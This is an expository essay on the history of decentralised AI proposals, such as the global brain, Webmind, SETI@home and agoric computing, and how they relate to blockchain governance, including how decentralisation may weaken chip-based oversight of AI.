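# Decentralised AI and its governance: the proposals of the 1990s and early 2000s and their relation to blockchain

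## What was proposed, and three meanings of "decentralised"

Decentralised artificial intelligence is AI that no single owner controls, either because its parts run on many people's computers or because many people must agree on what it does. The idea goes back to two families of proposals from the 1990s. Some researchers imagined a mind spread over the internet. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* defines this "global brain" as the intelligent network that all people form together with their computers and communication links, and says that no person, organisation or computer controls it. Ben Goertzel, who co-founded a research group on the subject in 1996, also started a company, Webmind, to build an AI for networked computers. Other writers, mostly programmers and economists, wanted money, contracts and political decisions that needed no central authority. Their proposals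 included Wei Dai's electronic currency, b-money, and Robin Hanson's futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. From 2009, blockchain projects took up parts of both families, and some of their backers now say that advanced AI is safer when no company or government holds it alone.

That last claim is in dispute, and the two sides often cite the same facts. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterweights and Complementarities*, worry that data, computing power and control are concentrating in a few large firms, and they propose blockchain as a counterweight. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes the concentration of computing power from the regulator's side. Governments can hope to govern AI through its chips because chips are easy to detect and count and have few suppliers. Training on scattered consumer machines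 would make this approach less effective. Decentralising AI to free it from a few firms may therefore also weaken oversight. The size of both effects depends on what is decentralised.

### The internet of 1995 to 2002

The proposals relied on three things that were new at the time. One was a large stock of home computers that sat idle for most of the day. MIT Technology Review's *Calling All Idle Computers* (1999) said that a supercomputer no longer had to be one machine in a laboratory, because ordinary computers could share a job when idle. *The People's Supercomputer* (2000) expected a billion personal computers within a few years. It also reported a forecast that the number of homes with cable or DSL lines would grow from about 1 million to 15 million by 2003, which mattered because those lines were always on.

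Another was Java, a programming language from 1995 whose programs ran on any common type of machine, even inside a web page. People tried AI experiments with it almost at once. distributedcomputing.info's *Internet-based Distributed Computing Projects* lists one that had ended by mid-1998. It used a Java program to run genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by variation and selection, to steer simulated ants along a trail.

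Public-key cryptography already existed when Philip Zimmermann's free program PGP brought it to home computers in 1991. Each user has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. Anyone with the public key can check that a message was signed with the matching private key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, stresses that people who neither know nor trust each other can therefore verify who authorised what. Previously, they usually needed a bank or a notary to do this.

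### Three senses of one word

People call a system "decentralised" when it has any of these properties:

- *Dispersed hardware*: the computing happens on many machines in many places.
- *Dispersed ownership*: many independent parties hold a working copy or a part of the system and can act on their own.
- *Shared decision-making*: an action needs the agreement of many parties under a common rule.

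A bank with data centres on three continents has dispersed hardware, but one board of directors controls all of it. An AI model has open weights when its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to run or change. Ownership of such a model is dispersed even if each copy sits on a single machine.

Dispersed ownership is easily confused with shared decision-making, but it lets anybody act alone, which shared decision-making prevents. Suppose a thousand laboratories each hold a model that could do serious harm. Under dispersed ownership, the most reckless laboratory can cause that harm unaided. If using the model takes 501 votes, that laboratory has only one vote, but so does a cautious laboratory that wants to shut the model down.

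Vitalik Buterin, the programmer behind the Ethereum blockchain, drew a related distinction in his 2017 essay *The meaning of decentralization*, which the Foundation for Economic Education reprinted as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. His "architectural" axis, which corresponds to dispersed hardware, measures how many physical computers make up a system and how many can fail at once. His "political" axis counts the people or organisations that ultimately control those computers, regardless of whether they act separately or jointly. His "logical" axis covers that question by testing whether both halves of a system would carry on if it were cut in two, users included. The English language would survive the cut, but blockchains do badly on the test because all their users depend on one agreed state. Buterin accepts that this makes disputes harder to settle by going separate ways.

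*Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) describes decentralisation in terms of graphs. For a component of a system, such as its data, and an "anchor", such as ownership or authority, it counts three things: δ, the separate instances of the component; λ, the points of the network that support it; and μ, the distinct centres to which it traces back under the chosen anchor. A component with a large λ and a μ of 1 is both distributed and centralised. The paper's running example is federated learning, in which many devices train a model on their own data and send updates to a central server, which merges them. Machine-learning papers often call this decentralised because the data stay on the devices, but its graph is a star with one server in the middle.

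"Decentralised" is still often used more loosely. *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Ecosystem* (2026) uses it to cover geographical distribution, ownership, governance and access permissions, and credits the four together with better flexibility, reliability and security. A reader cannot tell which of the four is supposed to produce these improvements.

### SETI@home and distributed.net

Two volunteer projects of the late 1990s used widely dispersed hardware but had neither of the other properties. SETI@home, at the University of California, Berkeley, searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. According to the team's own retrospective, *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a program at Berkeley cut the recordings into work units, each holding about 107 seconds of a radio band just under 10 kHz wide. A volunteer's computer fetched a unit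 from the central server, analysed it and returned any unusual signals. Volunteers' computers exchanged nothing with one another. The project started in May 1999 and peaked at about a million active participants. Its directors had hoped for 100,000, according to *The People's Supercomputer*.

The Berkeley team made the decisions, choosing the data, writing the analysis and setting the test for a valid result. Since some machines overheated and some volunteers cheated to gain credit, the server sent each unit to two computers and accepted the result only if the answers matched; otherwise it sent the unit to a third. This checked only the arithmetic, and the team could change the rule, so it was only a little like voting. The team later exempted computers with a good record from most of the checks, which cut the computing power lost to checking from half to a few percent.

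Volunteers had one small power at the start, because a new version of the analysis reached their machines only if they installed it. They lost that power in 2005, when the project moved to BOINC, a general platform for volunteer computing that could update the analysis without them. But with BOINC they could also run client programs of their own, and the team made many of these official. Earlier, the team had kept the source code secret. Dan Werthimer, one of the project's scientists, explained in *Coding Compendium* that this was for security and to make sure that everybody did exactly the same computation.

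The volunteers owned the computers, but they hardly had dispersed ownership, because a computer cut off from Berkeley had no recordings to analyse and nowhere to send a result. In the terms of Szeląg and colleagues, the analysis had a λ in the hundreds of thousands and, with authority as the anchor, a μ of 1. The project's end fits this reading, since the university's decision alone idled a network of some 140,000 computers. In 2020 the university announced that it would stop sending out work on 31 March, because it had analysed all the data it needed for the time being and because, as SETI Institute's *SETI@home Going into Hibernation* reports, managing the volunteers' processing took a lot of labour.

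The volunteers of distributed.net searched for secret keys by brute force, in contests that the security firm RSA Labs set up to test its ciphers. The group's page *Project RC5* records that they found a 56-bit key in October 1997, after 250 days, and a 64-bit key in July 2002, after 1,757 days. Mithral's *Geneology of some projects*, a history by one of the founders, accurately labels the design "client-server", because central servers handed out blocks of keys and collected the answers.

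The 64-bit search shows the risk of such a design, because its volunteers made the work faster but could not protect it from a fault at the centre. *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* (2002) reports that 331,252 participants tested about 85% of the 2<sup>64</sup> possible keys. A home computer in Tokyo returned the right key on 14 July, but scripts on the central machine, the "keymaster", had broken, and nobody noticed it until 12 August.

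The participants did make one decision together, choosing the charity that would receive $6,000 of the $10,000 prize. They had one vote for each work unit completed, so someone with ten computers had roughly ten times as many votes as someone with one. Voting power in proportion to resources also appears in blockchain governance, though nothing suggests that anyone copied it from this example.

People often called these projects "peer-to-peer". SETI@home's director, David Anderson, objects to the label in *A brief history of BOINC*, and he has a point, since the peers never communicated with each other. They did not need to, because each computer could test its keys or analyse its stretch of radio noise without results from the others. The parts of a mind would presumably have to exchange information all the time, so the success of both projects is weak evidence that a mind could run in the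 same way.

### Blockchains, from one payment to a whole organisation

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement without a trusted record-keeper. This example follows one payment through the steps that Yaga and colleagues describe. Alice has received 5 coins and wants to pay Bob 3 of them.

1. Alice's software writes a transaction. The input points to the earlier payment that gave her the 5 coins. The outputs assign 3 coins to Bob's address, a short string derived from his public key, and 2 coins back to Alice as change.
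2. Alice signs the transaction with her private key.
3. Her software sends it to the network. Every computer that stores the full record checks the signature against her public key and makes sure that she has not already spent those 5 coins.
4. One computer gathers this and other waiting transactions into a block and publishes it. In Bitcoin, a contest of computing work settles which computer that is.
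5. The other computers check the block and add it to their own copies. The payment is now on record.

A hash function, H, protects the record from later changes. It turns data of any length into a short digest, and altering a single bit produces a completely different digest. The header of block *n* contains H(data of block *n*) and H(header of block *n* − 1). If somebody later changes Bob's 3 coins to 4, the digest of that block's data no longer matches the one in its header. Correcting the header changes the header's own digest, which breaks the link in the next block, and so on to the end of the chain. A forger would have to redo every later block and then get the rest of the network to accept the new version.

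None of this determines who may publish blocks. Anyone may do so on a "permissionless" blockchain, while a "permissioned" one requires approval from some authority. If that authority is a single company, users have to trust it much as they would a bank. Such a system can be decentralised only in the sense that its hardware is dispersed. Li and colleagues are hopeful about blockchain but concede that using it does not guarantee decentralisation.

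Alice's coins are a simple example of tokens, which are transferable units recorded on a blockchain. Many projects use the same token for both payment and voting. A smart contract is an agreement written as a program that carries out its own terms. For example, it might hold 100 tokens and release them to a builder once two of three named inspectors have signed. The computers that keep the blockchain run the program and record the outcome. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an organisation that puts its funds and rules into smart contracts and lets its members change them by voting. Payments that the code allows don't need a treasurer's approval, and a treasurer can't block them unless the code provides for it.

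A fork is a split in which some participants copy a system and continue it under different rules. If Alice and Bob's network forks after the payment, Bob has 3 coins on each of the two records, though their value depends on how many people stay with each. On a public blockchain, shared decision-making governs what enters the record. Dispersed ownership lets a minority that loses a decision fork the system, because its members already hold complete copies, whereas SETI@home's volunteers could only stop taking part.

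### Ten dates

- 1988: Timothy May circulates *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which predicts that cryptography will let people trade and make contracts anonymously, beyond the control of governments.
- 1996: Francis Heylighen and Ben Goertzel found the Global Brain Group.
- 1998: Wei Dai publishes b-money.
- 1999: SETI@home begins to send out work.
- 2000: Robin Hanson sets out futarchy.
- 2008: Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto publishes the design of Bitcoin, and the network starts the next year.
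- 2013: Buterin, aged nineteen, publishes the paper behind Ethereum, which, as the publisher of his *Proof of Stake* puts it, aimed to extend Bitcoin's shared power to organisations.
- 2016: An attacker drains The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and most of Ethereum's users adopt a fork that reverses the loss.
- 2017: SingularityNET, which Goertzel co-founded, sells tokens for a marketplace of AI services.
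- 2026: Li and colleagues call for research on "decentralized intelligence" to counter the concentration of AI.

### What the evidence can show

Texts and citations are the evidence for whether the later projects descend from the early proposals. A text from 1998 proves that somebody had the idea by then, and a citation to it proves that a later author knew of it, or at least wished to acknowledge it. A resemblance alone may be coincidence. Questions about safety and control need other kinds of evidence. Case histories show that something can happen, but seldom how often. Measurements of who holds the votes in a blockchain project are more systematic, but one person may hold many accounts, and an exchange may hold one account for thousands of people. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually among a few participants with little at stake. An engineering trial shows that a method works at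 the scale tested, which for AI training may be far below the scale that causes concern. Mathematical models are not limited to a particular scale, but their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions.

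## Proposals for a mind spread across the internet, 1995 to 2002

The idea of a global brain is older than the web. P2P Foundation's *Global Brain* credits the theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin with the "noosphere", a layer of shared thought around the Earth, and H. G. Wells with a "world brain" that would make all knowledge available to everyone. The usual name comes from *The Global Brain*, a 1983 book by the British physicist Peter Russell. These writers said little about how it would work. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that no proposal he had read explained clearly how the network would learn, think, solve problems or discover new concepts. He and his collaborator Johan Bollen, both at the Free University of Brussels, tried to explain this.

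### A web that adjusts to its users

In 1995, web authors wrote links by hand, and none of them knew more than a tiny part of the web. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, proposed that links should instead grow stronger or weaker according to how people used them. They borrowed this principle from Hebb's rule for neural networks, under which a connection grows stronger when the units it joins are active together.

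Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, tested this on 150 common English nouns. Their program gave every noun a link to every other, with a small random strength. A visitor saw one noun and its ten strongest links, clicked the word that seemed most closely related, and then saw that word with its own ten links. Three rules changed the strengths after each click. If a visitor went from "dog" to "cat" to "mouse", these links gained:

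| Rule | Link that gains strength | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | dog → cat; cat → mouse | 1 each |
| Transitivity | dog → mouse | 0.5 |
| Symmetry | cat → dog; mouse → cat | 0.3 each |

The frequency rule strengthens links that people choose, while transitivity and symmetry introduce candidates that nobody has clicked yet. After a few such visits, "mouse" may enter the ten links shown under "dog", but it stays there only if people then choose it. Links never lose strength, so a neglected one drops down the list only when others overtake it.

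The experiment ran twice, for a few weeks each time and with over 600 participants per run, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment*. Only the second run used the symmetry rule. At the start, the random list under "mind" included "table", "party" and "wife". After 600 clicks across the whole network, "thought" and "idea" led the list, and after 4,200 they were followed by "knowledge", "view" and "education". The nouns also fell into sensible groups, such as time ("age", "century", "evening") and control ("authority", "power", "influence"). The groups from the two runs overlapped by 76%, though Bollen and Heylighen say that two runs are too few to show that the result is stable.

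The apparent success is partly due to arithmetic, because a gain of 1 matters far more to a link with a strength of 2 than to one with a strength of 200. The lists would therefore have stabilised even if the associations were mediocre. The experimenters also described an attractor effect, in which popular words drew visitors whose clicks strengthened the paths to those words, while words off the main routes got few visits and stayed badly connected. Symmetry reduced this problem because every path into a popular cluster also produced a weaker path out.

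All of this ran on one server in Brussels. Extending it to the web would have required servers to exchange data on which page a visitor had viewed two pages earlier, which the web's communication protocol did not allow. Each server would then have kept the learned links for its own pages, and all the links would have changed according to a common rule. This design combines dispersed ownership with a weak form of shared decision-making, in which visitors in effect vote by clicking, without thinking of it as voting.

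Bollen and Heylighen expected the complaint that such voting favours the conventional. They answered that an author's own links would stay in place, and that specialised pages attract specialists, whose clicks compete only with other clicks on the same page. This is a fair reply for honest users, but none of the three rules would have stopped someone from promoting a page by clicking on it repeatedly under different names. Posing as many users to gain votes or influence is now called a Sybil attack.

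### Searching by activation

The learned links were meant to support a kind of search that does not depend on exact words. Heylighen and Bollen's example is a dog that keeps licking mirrors, whose owner wonders whether it is ill. A keyword search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" misses a document about animals that like to touch glass. Spreading activation can find it, in these steps:

1. Each word in the question receives some activation, a number that stands for its relevance.
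2. Each active node passes activation along its links, in proportion to their strength.
3. A node that receives activation from several sides adds it up. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of node *i* and *w<sub>ij</sub>* the strength of its link to node *j*, then node *j* receives Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>a<sub>i</sub>*.
4. The process repeats until some document stands out or the activation becomes too weak.

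Suppose "dog", "licking" and "mirror" each start with an activation of 1 and pass 0.6 to "animal", 0.4 to "touching" and 0.5 to "glass", respectively. If each of those then passes half its activation to the document about animals and glass, the document ends up with 0.75. A document about dogs alone would get activation only from "dog".

Software agents would spread activation across a web with thousands of servers. An agent that found several promising links would split into copies, each carrying a share of the activation, and copies that arrived at the same page would combine their shares. To keep the agents from multiplying like viruses, Heylighen and Bollen gave each a limited supply of activation and a threshold below which it could not copy itself. They suggested that the supply might depend on how much computing the user was willing to pay for, so users with more money could have asked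 harder questions.

They tested the method on the 150 nouns with a game in which a player guesses a word from clues. Given "control" and "society", the network produced "government". Heylighen thought it played about as well as a person, within its tiny vocabulary, but he gave no scores.

### Turchin's metasystem transition

Heylighen expected the web to do more than improve searches, and he took his account of what it might become from Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist. The two worked together on Principia Cybernetica, a project to build a philosophy on evolution and on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

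Turchin's main concept is the metasystem transition, which he and Cliff Joslyn define in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*. Take a system S, make some number of copies, possibly with variations, and unite them in a new system S′. Add a mechanism that controls how the copies behave and how S′ produces them. S′ is then a metasystem, and its creation is a metasystem transition. If A is the highest activity in the old system, the new one has an activity A′ such that

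control of A = A′.

Turchin and Joslyn apply the formula repeatedly to describe the steps from the first moving animals to civilisation. Control of position is movement, control of movement is the simple reflex, and some steps later control of association is human thinking and control of human thinking is culture. Their standard example is the many-celled organism, which unites cells that could once live alone. Heylighen and Bollen applied the same sequence of levels to the web. The web had reached the level of complex reflexes with fixed links. Links that adjust themselves would bring it to learning, and agents that combine distant ideas would bring it to thinking. They placed "metarationality" above thinking, and defined it as the ability to create new concepts and rules and so to change one's own way of thinking.

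The definition of a metasystem transition requires a mechanism of control, whereas the global brain is supposed to have no controller. Both can be true if the control lies in rules that all the parts follow. Turchin and Joslyn note that control in the earliest many-celled organisms only meant holding the cells together, which the laws of nature did without any separate organ. Later organisms, however, developed nervous systems. The theory therefore predicts that the parts will come under more control, but not whether that control will end up in one place. Heylighen wrote in Principia Cybernetica Web's *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain* that joining people's brains through the web would not be enough for a metasystem transition, because something must also steer the thinking that goes on in them.

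In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin (1977) warned that a crude comparison of society with an organism could lead to a totalitarian state. He had reason to worry, since his institute had dismissed him in 1974 after he defended the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. He answered that a theory may be true even if people can vulgarise it. This is a sound defence of a theory about evolution, but it is less reassuring as a defence of a proposal to build such an organism.

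Heylighen and Bollen also asked whether people would agree to such close links with a system they only partly controlled. They imagined that anyone who wanted answers from it would have to supply knowledge in return. Because people keep the knowledge they share, the two expected little conflict between the individual and the whole, and saw copyright and patents as the main difficulty. Their scheme gives people a reason to contribute but no say over the rules, and a person who depended on the system for knowledge would find it hard to leave.

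### Goertzel's argument from scale

Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician, came to the subject from artificial intelligence, where he thought the most serious problem was the weakness of computers. In his essay *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, also known as "World Wide Brain", he argued that the best machines had less power than a chicken's brain. Researchers therefore tested their programs on toy problems, and when a program failed, nobody could tell whether the idea was wrong or the computer was too weak.

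One answer would be to build an enormous computer. Goertzel imagined a team that starts in 1996 to wire together 100,000 of the best chips then on sale and needs three years to design, build and debug the machine. If the speed of new chips doubles every eighteen months, then *t* years after 1996 the machine is worth

100,000 × 2<sup>−*t*/1.5</sup>

chips of the latest kind. That makes 25,000 when the team finishes in 1999. By 2002 it is 6,250, which Goertzel gives as "around 6,500". He concluded that an AI should run on a system whose parts people can replace one at a time, and that such a system already existed. The owners of the web's computers were upgrading them all the time.

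The arithmetic is correct, but it shows a disadvantage of machines that nobody can upgrade, not of single ownership. A company can replace the processors in its own data centre year by year and stay as up to date as a million households. The web's real advantage was that other people had already paid for the machines.

Goertzel also claimed that the web's computers combined already had enough power to support human-level intelligence. His own figures do not support this. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons or more and that a workstation could simulate a network of hundreds of simplified ones. At 500 neurons per workstation, matching even his lowest estimate would take 200 million workstations, but Heylighen and Bollen estimated that the web had tens of millions of users in 1996. This calculation also ignores the time messages take to travel between machines.

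Sources disagree about when Goertzel wrote this essay. Heylighen mentions a 1996 proposal by Goertzel for a "WorldWideBrain", while an online library lists the essay as Goertzel (2002), *World Wide Brain*, without explaining the date. The essay can't date from 2002, because Goertzel describes a book of his own as "to be published in 1997" and expects to show a prototype in mid-1997. He also mentions a satire that *Wired* ran in mid-1996 and an earlier draft of the essay, "WorldWideBrain: Using the WorldWideWeb to Implement Globally Distributed Cognition", whose title closely matches Heylighen's description. So the draft dates from 1996 and the essay from late 1996 or early 1997. The library may have taken its date from Goertzel's 2002 book *Creating Internet Intelligence*.

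### A mind made of websites

Goertzel's "psynet" model was his account of what a mind needs besides computing power. In the model, a mind is a population of small agents that transform, create and destroy one another. Many of them recognise patterns in the others, and each pattern they find becomes a new agent. Most agents soon disappear, but some groups last because their members keep recreating each other. If A and B produce C, B and C produce A, and A and C produce B, then all three persist although each copy is short-lived. Goertzel held that memories, perceptions and the self are groups of this kind. They form a "dual network", in which each item is linked to related items and has a place in a hierarchy from the specific to the general. He conceded that no experiment had specifically confirmed the model.

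His first design, WebMind, treated web pages as the agents. A new page would move around the network until it found neighbours with related content. Activation would then spread from it, and the most active pages would get more freedom to search for better links.

Goertzel knew that nobody controlled the web or could impose this on it, so he proposed that individual websites install the software and become "MindSites". A MindSite at the University of Western Australia, for example, would keep a short index of the contents of the MindSite at the University of South Australia and use it to decide when to search there. It would also infer, from the pages the other site sent, how that site represented it. Activation would flow between all MindSites, and Goertzel hoped that a larger mind would emerge from these exchanges.

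This design had the most widely dispersed ownership of any from the period. Each institution would have run its own MindSite on its own machine and could have unplugged it without asking anybody. Mark Humphrys, of Dublin City University, later suggested a similar system called the "World-Wide-Mind", because AI might be too big for any single laboratory. Researchers would put their programs on their own servers, and another server would query several of these "minds" and select from the actions they proposed. Whoever ran that server would therefore have controlled that particular combination of minds.

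### Webmind and Webworld

Goertzel and some friends founded Intelligenesis, later renamed Webmind Inc., probably in the autumn of 1997. Goertzel (2001) says in *Webmind* that the company closed in late March 2001, three and a half years after its founding, though some sources give 1998 as the founding year. At its peak, 50 scientists and engineers on four continents worked on the software.

By then the design had changed a great deal, and Webmind stored its knowledge in its own network of nodes and links, with about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link. A node might stand for a concept, a goal or a procedure, and a link for a relation such as similarity or "is a kind of". Activation spread along the links, much as in Heylighen and Bollen's scheme. A node's activation and recent usefulness determined its importance, which in turn determined how much processor time it received.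 Programs called wanderers moved around the network and added links. Other processes merged or split nodes to form new concepts, and deleted unimportant nodes to save memory.

Webmind had to reason because it deleted observations. If it had kept every observation of a bird, it could have looked up whether birds ever fall. Instead, it kept only the generalisations that birds fly and that flying things can fall, so it had to infer the answer.

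The hardest task was to learn procedures, which Goertzel called schemas. The software would:

1. pick an important goal that it was failing to reach in some situation;
2. estimate by inference how well its existing procedures would serve that goal;
3. assemble new procedures from parts that had helped with similar goals;
4. combine and mutate the most promising ones, as in genetic programming;
5. give credit to those that worked, so that it would use them again.

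Webmind's background work, such as learning procedures and language, needed more computing than the company's machines could provide, but it was not urgent. Goertzel's team therefore designed Webworld, a lighter program to which Webmind would send this work. Volunteers could download it to an ordinary PC, even one with a slow connection. Copies of Webworld could also exchange agents and messages with each other, unlike the volunteers' machines in SETI@home.

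The 2001 plan for Webmind retreated from the 1996 essay's idea of a mind spread over the internet, in which the websites themselves were to be the mind. Most of Webmind would have run on a few dozen powerful PCs in one cluster, and Goertzel thought that real-time conversation might need a single supercomputer. Only the slow work would have gone to the public's computers. He had been right that the web's computers could supply extra power, but his engineering had led him to keep the parts that needed fast communication close together.

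The goals were also set centrally. Webmind was to seek "happiness", a number that rose when its users were happy, when it discovered something interesting and when somebody pressed a reward button. The developers intended to change this definition by hand as the system matured, and to automate the process later. Anyone who could change the definition would have controlled the whole system's goals, however many volunteers lent it their computers.

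### Who would have controlled an intelligent internet

The 2001 article also contains a plan for the internet of the following five years, in three layers.

- *Client computers.* These belong to ordinary users. Some merely display results, while others run Webworld or a similar program. Their owners could have withdrawn them at any time, but other machines would have chosen the work. This is dispersed hardware of the kind that SETI@home had.
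- *Commercial servers.* They handle sales, payments and stock, and buy intelligence from the AI servers. Each company would have controlled its own, as companies did already.
- *Clusters of AI servers.* Each cluster is a separate mind, either a Webmind or another company's system. In Goertzel's phrase they would collectively "drive" the whole net, by handing out problems to the clients and giving advice to the commercial servers. Each cluster would have answered to its owner. Goertzel suggests that Yahoo, for instance, might have one.

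Most of the power would have been in the third layer, with ownership spread among perhaps a few dozen firms. Goertzel expected the clusters to share a language, but he described no way for them or the public to make decisions together or overrule a cluster that caused harm. He later described Webmind as a DAO, but this plan offers little support for the comparison because it has no members or votes.

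A market might have done some of the coordination. Goertzel wrote *Wild Computing* (1999) while he was chairman of Intelligenesis. The book includes chapters on the internet economy as a complex system and on a common protocol for agents. He envisaged agents that bid for the software components they needed, an approach close to the "agoric computing" that other researchers had proposed in 1988. Bidding can settle who gets a scarce component but not whether anyone should use it, and it gives the most influence to the agents with the most money.

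Goertzel wanted computing power and Heylighen wanted better-organised knowledge. None of these designs spread the mind out to make it safer. Goertzel argued later, in 2012 and 2026, that decentralised control would make advanced AI safer. But the question of whether a global brain would be good for people did come up at the time.

### The dispute over a sane or insane brain

Heylighen ran a mailing list called the Global Brain Study Group, which admitted only people who had published on the subject. Goertzel, who quotes the discussion at length in his essay, was struck by how little the members disagreed. The admission rule probably explains much of the agreement, since few people write about a global brain unless they believe in it.

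Russell started the main argument by asking whether the growing brain would turn out sane or insane. He had counted 19 characteristics of living organisms and found all of them except reproduction in human society. He worried that society also resembled a cancer, whose cells multiply at the expense of the body and finally destroy it. He believed that a self-centred and materialistic civilisation was doing the same to the planet. He argued that a brain made of such people would have the same fault unless they first changed inwardly.

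Turchin largely agreed. His "optimistic scenario" was a calamity terrible enough to make humanity give up its "militant individualism" but mild enough to leave survivors, who would then need the new philosophy that Principia Cybernetica was preparing. The biologist Gregory Stock thought Russell was too hard on people. He considered selfishness and short-sightedness natural, and thought modern society was on the whole a success.

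The physicist Gottfried Mayer-Kress disputed the argument that selfish parts make a sick whole. Every part of a complex system pursues its own interest, he wrote, including the cells of a healthy body. A larger order becomes stable when the parts find that they do better by supporting it, as citizens do when they pay taxes. This requires communication good enough for the system to detect and suppress violations. In a world with a global brain, China would see that it was better off without mass car ownership, and Brazil that it gained by keeping its rainforest. By this reasoning, a global brain would cure the selfishness that Russell feared. However, Mayer-Kress did not say who would write the rules or judge what counted as a violation.

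A global brain has no society to compare it with, so Goertzel defined its sanity by whether its parts understood each other. This made sanity an engineering problem, because designers could write software that helped the parts to cooperate. People and AI agents could also repair the mind while it was running, which nobody can do with a human brain. The main danger he saw was that the most profitable global brain might not be the sanest.

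This answer has two problems. First, a system whose parts understand each other perfectly may still do great harm to everybody outside it, as a well-run army can. Second, repairs require somebody with access to the whole system and the authority to change it, but Goertzel had said in the same essay that nobody controlled the web or could enforce intelligence on it from above. If so, nobody could enforce sanity on it either, at least not on a MindSite whose owner refused the repair.

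Paulo Garrido, writing on a related mailing list, rejected the aim itself. He argued that society should be a tool that enlarges the power and freedom of individuals, whereas an organism must limit the freedom of its components, in this case people, in order to exist. If society became such an organism, he wrote, "most probably we should KILL such a being". He made an exception for a system that enlarged the freedom of every individual.

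Garrido's objection applies directly to Mayer-Kress's proposal, in which the brain stays healthy by suppressing violations, and it holds whether or not the brain is sane. Goertzel called the remarks somewhat paranoid but took them seriously. He replied that every major change in society removes some freedoms and adds others, so no one can easily say whether freedom has grown. He also predicted that people would find the global brain irresistible, as they had found computers. That prediction does not answer Garrido's question about what people should do. If it is right, it strengthens Garrido's case for settling the terms before anyone builds the brain, because nobody would be able to refuse it afterwards.

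### Forecasts and outcomes

In April 2001 Goertzel still hoped to find new money, with which he expected to finish the first version of Webmind in 9 to 24 months and have its first moderately intelligent conversations in 2002. He expected the program to begin rewriting its own code within another couple of years, and to be far more intelligent than people a few years after that. None of this happened. The company had closed because the market for technology start-ups collapsed. Goertzel also admitted that the last version of the software was probably too slow and used too much memory to run all the code written for its core, and that the team had never tested some of its processes in realistic conditions or in interesting combinations. Because Webmind never really tested the idea of a mind on the internet, its failure is weak evidence against that idea.

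Goertzel's economic forecast was bolder. He predicted that AI programs would let producers and consumers negotiate directly, and that within ten years the only middlemen left would be those who dealt in information. By 2011 Amazon, eBay and Apple's App Store were among the most powerful middlemen in the world. They were arguably dealers in information, since much of their strength came from what they knew about buyers and sellers, but they also set terms and took a share of sales, which Goertzel had expected to end. He had assumed that easy access to information would weaken middlemen, but in these markets the companies that ran the marketplaces gained most of the information.

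Heylighen and Bollen's forecasts have held up better, perhaps because they were more modest. They expected nearly all human knowledge to be on the web within years, and software to answer vague questions such as the one about the dog and the mirror. Systems that learn from people's choices also spread. *Adaptive Webs for Heterarchies with Diverse Communities of Users* (Rocha, 2001), a paper for a workshop on the global brain held in Brussels in July 2001, discussed such systems, which Rocha and his colleagues were already building for the research library at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A chatbot can now discuss the question about the dog at length, drawing on what millions of people have written, much as Heylighen and Bollen hoped. But usually one company trains the chatbot, owns it and decides how it behaves.

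## Proposals for rule without a central authority, 1988 to 2002

Goertzel's AI servers had no way to make decisions together, and his software agents would have needed money that strangers could accept from one another. Other people were working on both problems at the time, though few had AI in mind. Most wanted to do without banks, courts or ministries, and two wanted to change how democracies make decisions.

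### Programs that pay rent

In 1988 Mark Miller, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Eric Drexler, of MIT, started from a problem inside computers. An operating system shares out processor time by fixed rules, such as giving every running process an equal turn. Suppose ten processes share a processor and one of them starts nine copies of itself. That process and its copies now get ten turns in every nineteen, where it used to get one in ten. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, saw this as a tragedy of the commons and proposed to replace the rules with a market. They called the approach "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace. It would work like this:

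1. Every resource, such as processor time or memory, has an owner, who charges programs for using it.
2. Programs bid for processor time in an auction. A bid can rise automatically while a program waits, so that it succeeds in the end.
3. Programs pay rent for the memory they occupy, and collect fees from other programs that want them to stay there. A program that nobody wants cannot pay its rent, and loses its place.
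4. Each program passes its costs on to whoever it serves, and may add a royalty for its author. The human user at the end of the chain pays for everything. If that user also owns the machine, the money simply circulates inside it.

A companion paper, Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), designed the auctions and the rents.

Prices would let each program make its own trade-offs. For example, a program that has calculated a result can store it or calculate it again whenever somebody asks. Miller and Drexler's rule is to store it if

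cost of storage < number of requests × cost of recalculating.

If a program receives ten requests an hour for a result that costs 0.5 to calculate each time, storing the result is worth up to 5 an hour. If demand from other programs raises the price of memory from 3 to 6 an hour, the program deletes the result. This decision doesn't require a central scheduler to track what the result was for.

As evidence that simple programs could trade sensibly, Miller and Drexler pointed to laboratory auctions in which people could only make and accept bids for abstract tokens. The participants knew no economic theory but soon reached the theoretically optimal prices, and Spencer Star had similar success using simple programs as traders. This evidence is decent for goods that are all alike, such as units of processor time, but weaker for services, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge.

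For services, buyers would have to rely on reputations. Miller and Drexler saw that a bad reputation doesn't deter offenders who can easily return under a new name. Buyers should therefore look for good records, and a newcomer without a record could deposit a bond with a third party that both sides trusted. Miller and Drexler also knew of no secure way to exchange money between mutually untrusted machines without a trusted bank. Their market would therefore have depended on banks, even though ownership of its programs and computers would have been widely dispersed.

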